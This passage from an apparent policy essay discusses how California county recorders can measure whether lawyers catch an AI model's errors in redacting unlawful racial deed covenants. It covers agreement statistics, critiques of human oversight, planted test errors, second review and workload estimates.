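70% is probably too low for an obvious false flag, such as a fair housing clause in clean type. It may be too high for a second covenant five pages after the highlighted one, because nothing on the page would draw a lawyer's attention to it.

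### When lawyers disagree

Measuring a catch rate requires agreement on what counts as an error. Reviewers should disagree far less about deeds than about the litigation documents in the studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, but even careful legal coding leaves some disputes. Worledge and colleagues had research assistants label each default-judgment file under written guidelines. Two assistants agreed on 88% to 97% of the files for the five requirements that produced any disagreement.

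Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every answer is the same, so the team also reported Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The assistants scored between 0.50 and 0.77. On one requirement they agreed 92% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.50 because chance would have produced about 84% agreement. The team therefore collected a third opinion on every file and used the majority opinion.

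Raw agreement would be almost meaningless in counsel's queue. If two lawyers reviewed the same 100 deeds and each refused a different one, they would agree on 98% of the deeds but have a kappa of about zero.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, cites studies that found extreme variation among judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. A county needs to settle its rule for clauses about age, families or "injurious" neighbors before it can count mistakes.

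### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring a human check can make matters worse. People are mostly unable to do the required oversight, he writes, so the rules make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before they adopt it.

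*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits that leaves the final decision to a caseworker. If the tool uses out-of-date personal data and the caseworker doesn't notice, someone may wrongly lose benefits.

When a lawyer approves every redaction, the approval covers only the deeds that the model flagged, not the covenants it missed. A county can truthfully announce that a lawyer approves every redaction, but residents may take this as assurance about the whole search.

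One response is to design the oversight better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which cites Green's paper, offers a framework for effective oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as mainly a problem of organizational design and only secondarily one of software. The default-judgment trial partly supports this response, because students with linked quotations caught most of the model's errors. If Santa Clara replaced the lawyer with fully automatic redaction, it would record all 86 wrong redactions instead of 26.

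Green's position doesn't require removing the lawyer, though, and he seems right to put the burden of proof on the county. A county that relies on sign-off as a safeguard should be able to say how many errors its lawyers catch. No California county has published that number yet.

### Planted errors and second readers

Planting known errors in counsel's queue is the most direct way to find out whether counsel catches mistakes. Airports already test screeners this way. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags, and that screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to retrain.

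If a county planted 60 wrong redactions and counsel caught 42, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. At that rate, counsel for Santa Clara would miss between about 17 and 37 of 86 errors, assuming the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. Counsel should know that the queue contains tests, and the recorder must make sure no test document can go on record.

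Planted errors may also improve attention, but probably not at this rate. Becker and colleagues had students look for letters that rarely appeared and mixed in extra trials with a known target. In one experiment with 32 students, the share of ordinary targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the team added one planted trial for every three real ones. The team's first experiment used one for every five, a ratio that would require about 1,700 fake redactions in Santa Clara. The county should plant errors mainly to measure counsel's work.

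The benefit also didn't carry over to other targets. In an experiment with 160 students, planting only one of two target letters didn't help them find the other. A county should therefore plant every kind of error it cares about: fair housing clauses, highlighting that covers an easement, second covenants without highlighting, and lawful age limits in senior housing.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) offers weaker support. In its survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across invented legal citations said they checked AI output more often. The students may have found the invented citations because they already checked more, so the survey can't show which came first.

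A second lawyer could also review a sample of deeds without seeing the first lawyer's decision, but the evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two readers reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms.

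A random sample for second review would need to be large. If 26 of about 8,540 approved deeds are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain none of them about 54% of the time. The county would do better to sample heavily from long subdivision documents, deeds from after 1960 and flags with low confidence scores. It should also mix in some refused deeds so that the second lawyer can't guess the first decision.

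### Reasons, workload and the whole document

The reason counsel refuses a redaction is worth recording, but Shasta County's plan for its database does not mention a field for it. Five choices would cover most refusals: no unlawful clause, too much highlighted, too little highlighted, wrong document, and unclear law. Ten refusals for excessive highlighting would suggest a fault in the software that draws the box, while ten refusals to redact fair housing clauses would suggest a fault in the model.

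*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, suggests that asking people for their reasons can also show how they use AI. Residents who changed a rating gave a mix of reasons, such as a finding they had overlooked or greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI. Counsel could similarly tick a box to show whether they based a decision on the highlighted clause or the whole document, though people don't always know or admit their reasons.

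The total number of refusals is also informative. With 86 errors and a 70% catch rate, counsel should refuse about 60 redactions. A count far below that could reflect either good screening by staff or automatic approval by counsel, and one approved mistake doesn't show which. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, likewise argues that proving bias usually takes many decisions.

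The evidence for a daily limit on reviews is indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. This makes long sessions of near-identical deeds look risky, but the study didn't test lawyers or establish a safe number per day. A county could start with 40 deeds a day, a little over three hours at five minutes each, and compare how many planted errors counsel catches early and late in a session. At that pace, one lawyer would need about 10 months to review Santa Clara's list, so the recorder would have to submit it in batches to stay within any three-month limit.

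Counsel should also have the whole document on screen, with the highlighting as a guide. Worledge and colleagues cite a trial with 206 law students in which highlighting cut reading time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. They also cite research showing that people rely less on wrong AI answers when they can check the evidence. No one has tested whether lawyers with the full deed open read past the highlighted clause, which could be done by planting a second covenant on a later page.

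### Approving the audit plan

Counsel could approve each redaction and also the plan for auditing the search. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. It recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can challenge it and what result triggers action. The paper didn't test how well reviewers work, so its point about oversight rests more on reasoning than on evidence, but it clearly applies to a lawyer who sees only flagged deeds.

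The plan could fit on one page listing the threshold, the sample size, the rule for failing and the name of the person who decides what happens next. Counsel's signature would make it harder for the county to change the rule after seeing a bad result. California law requires only the approval of redactions, so this step would be voluntary.

### Several counties together

Counties could learn more by testing their lawyers on the same documents. A shared file of 100 hard cases might include fair housing clauses on poor scans, old subdivision rules with a new notice attached, age limits, the Detroit clause about "injurious" buyers, and clauses restricting a house to one family. California keeps the unredacted originals public, so counties should be able to share most of these documents. The recorders' association could maintain the file and discuss it at its yearly meeting on best practices.

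Each county's counsel would decide the cases without seeing the others' answers. Suppose two lawyers review 100 redactions, and both approve 45, both refuse 40 and they disagree on 15. They agree on 85% of the cases. If one approves 55 in all and the other 50, their kappa is 0.70. On a file with so many doubtful cases, that figure is far more informative than 98% agreement on an ordinary queue. The 15 disputes would also be useful to discuss at the next meeting.

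Even lawyers who largely agree could share a mistaken view of the law, so the file should include the reasons for each answer and any court decision that settles the point.

A county in another state could use the same file but would need its own answers. In states where a judge decides or only an owner can act, a local lawyer has to determine what a flag leads to, and an approval from California has no legal force. Even within California, each county's own counsel or designee has to decide on each real deed. If counties copied the majority answer, the shared file would no longer measure disagreement.

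### Lawyers' time in small counties

The obvious objection is that small counties have few lawyers, and those lawyers have more urgent work. But counsel's workload depends on the number of covenants, not on the number of pages in the archive. For a county with Yolo's total of 1,172 documents, at an assumed five minutes each, the work might look like this:

| Task | Documents | Lawyer's hours |
|---|---|---|
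| Ordinary review | 1,172 | 98 |
| Planted errors | 60 | 5 |
| Blind second review | 120 | 10 |
| Shared hard cases | 100 | 8 |
| Reasons for refusals and the audit plan | – | About 4 |

The extra measures add about 27 hours, or a little over a quarter of the time the ordinary review takes. Long subdivision documents would take more than five minutes, so a county should time the first 50 before relying on these figures.

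The objection is stronger for a very small county. With 100 covenants, ordinary review takes about eight hours, but a test with 60 planted errors still takes five, and the county may have no second lawyer. Such counties could pool their planted errors and exchange second reviews. The statute lets counsel's "designee" make the decision, so several counties might share one reviewer if their lawyers agree that the word allows it.

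A county that can afford only some of these measures should start by logging reasons and planting errors. Logging costs almost nothing, and planting errors is the only method here that measures what share of errors counsel catches. If the lawyers catch 95% of the planted errors, the county can reasonably skip most of the second reviews.
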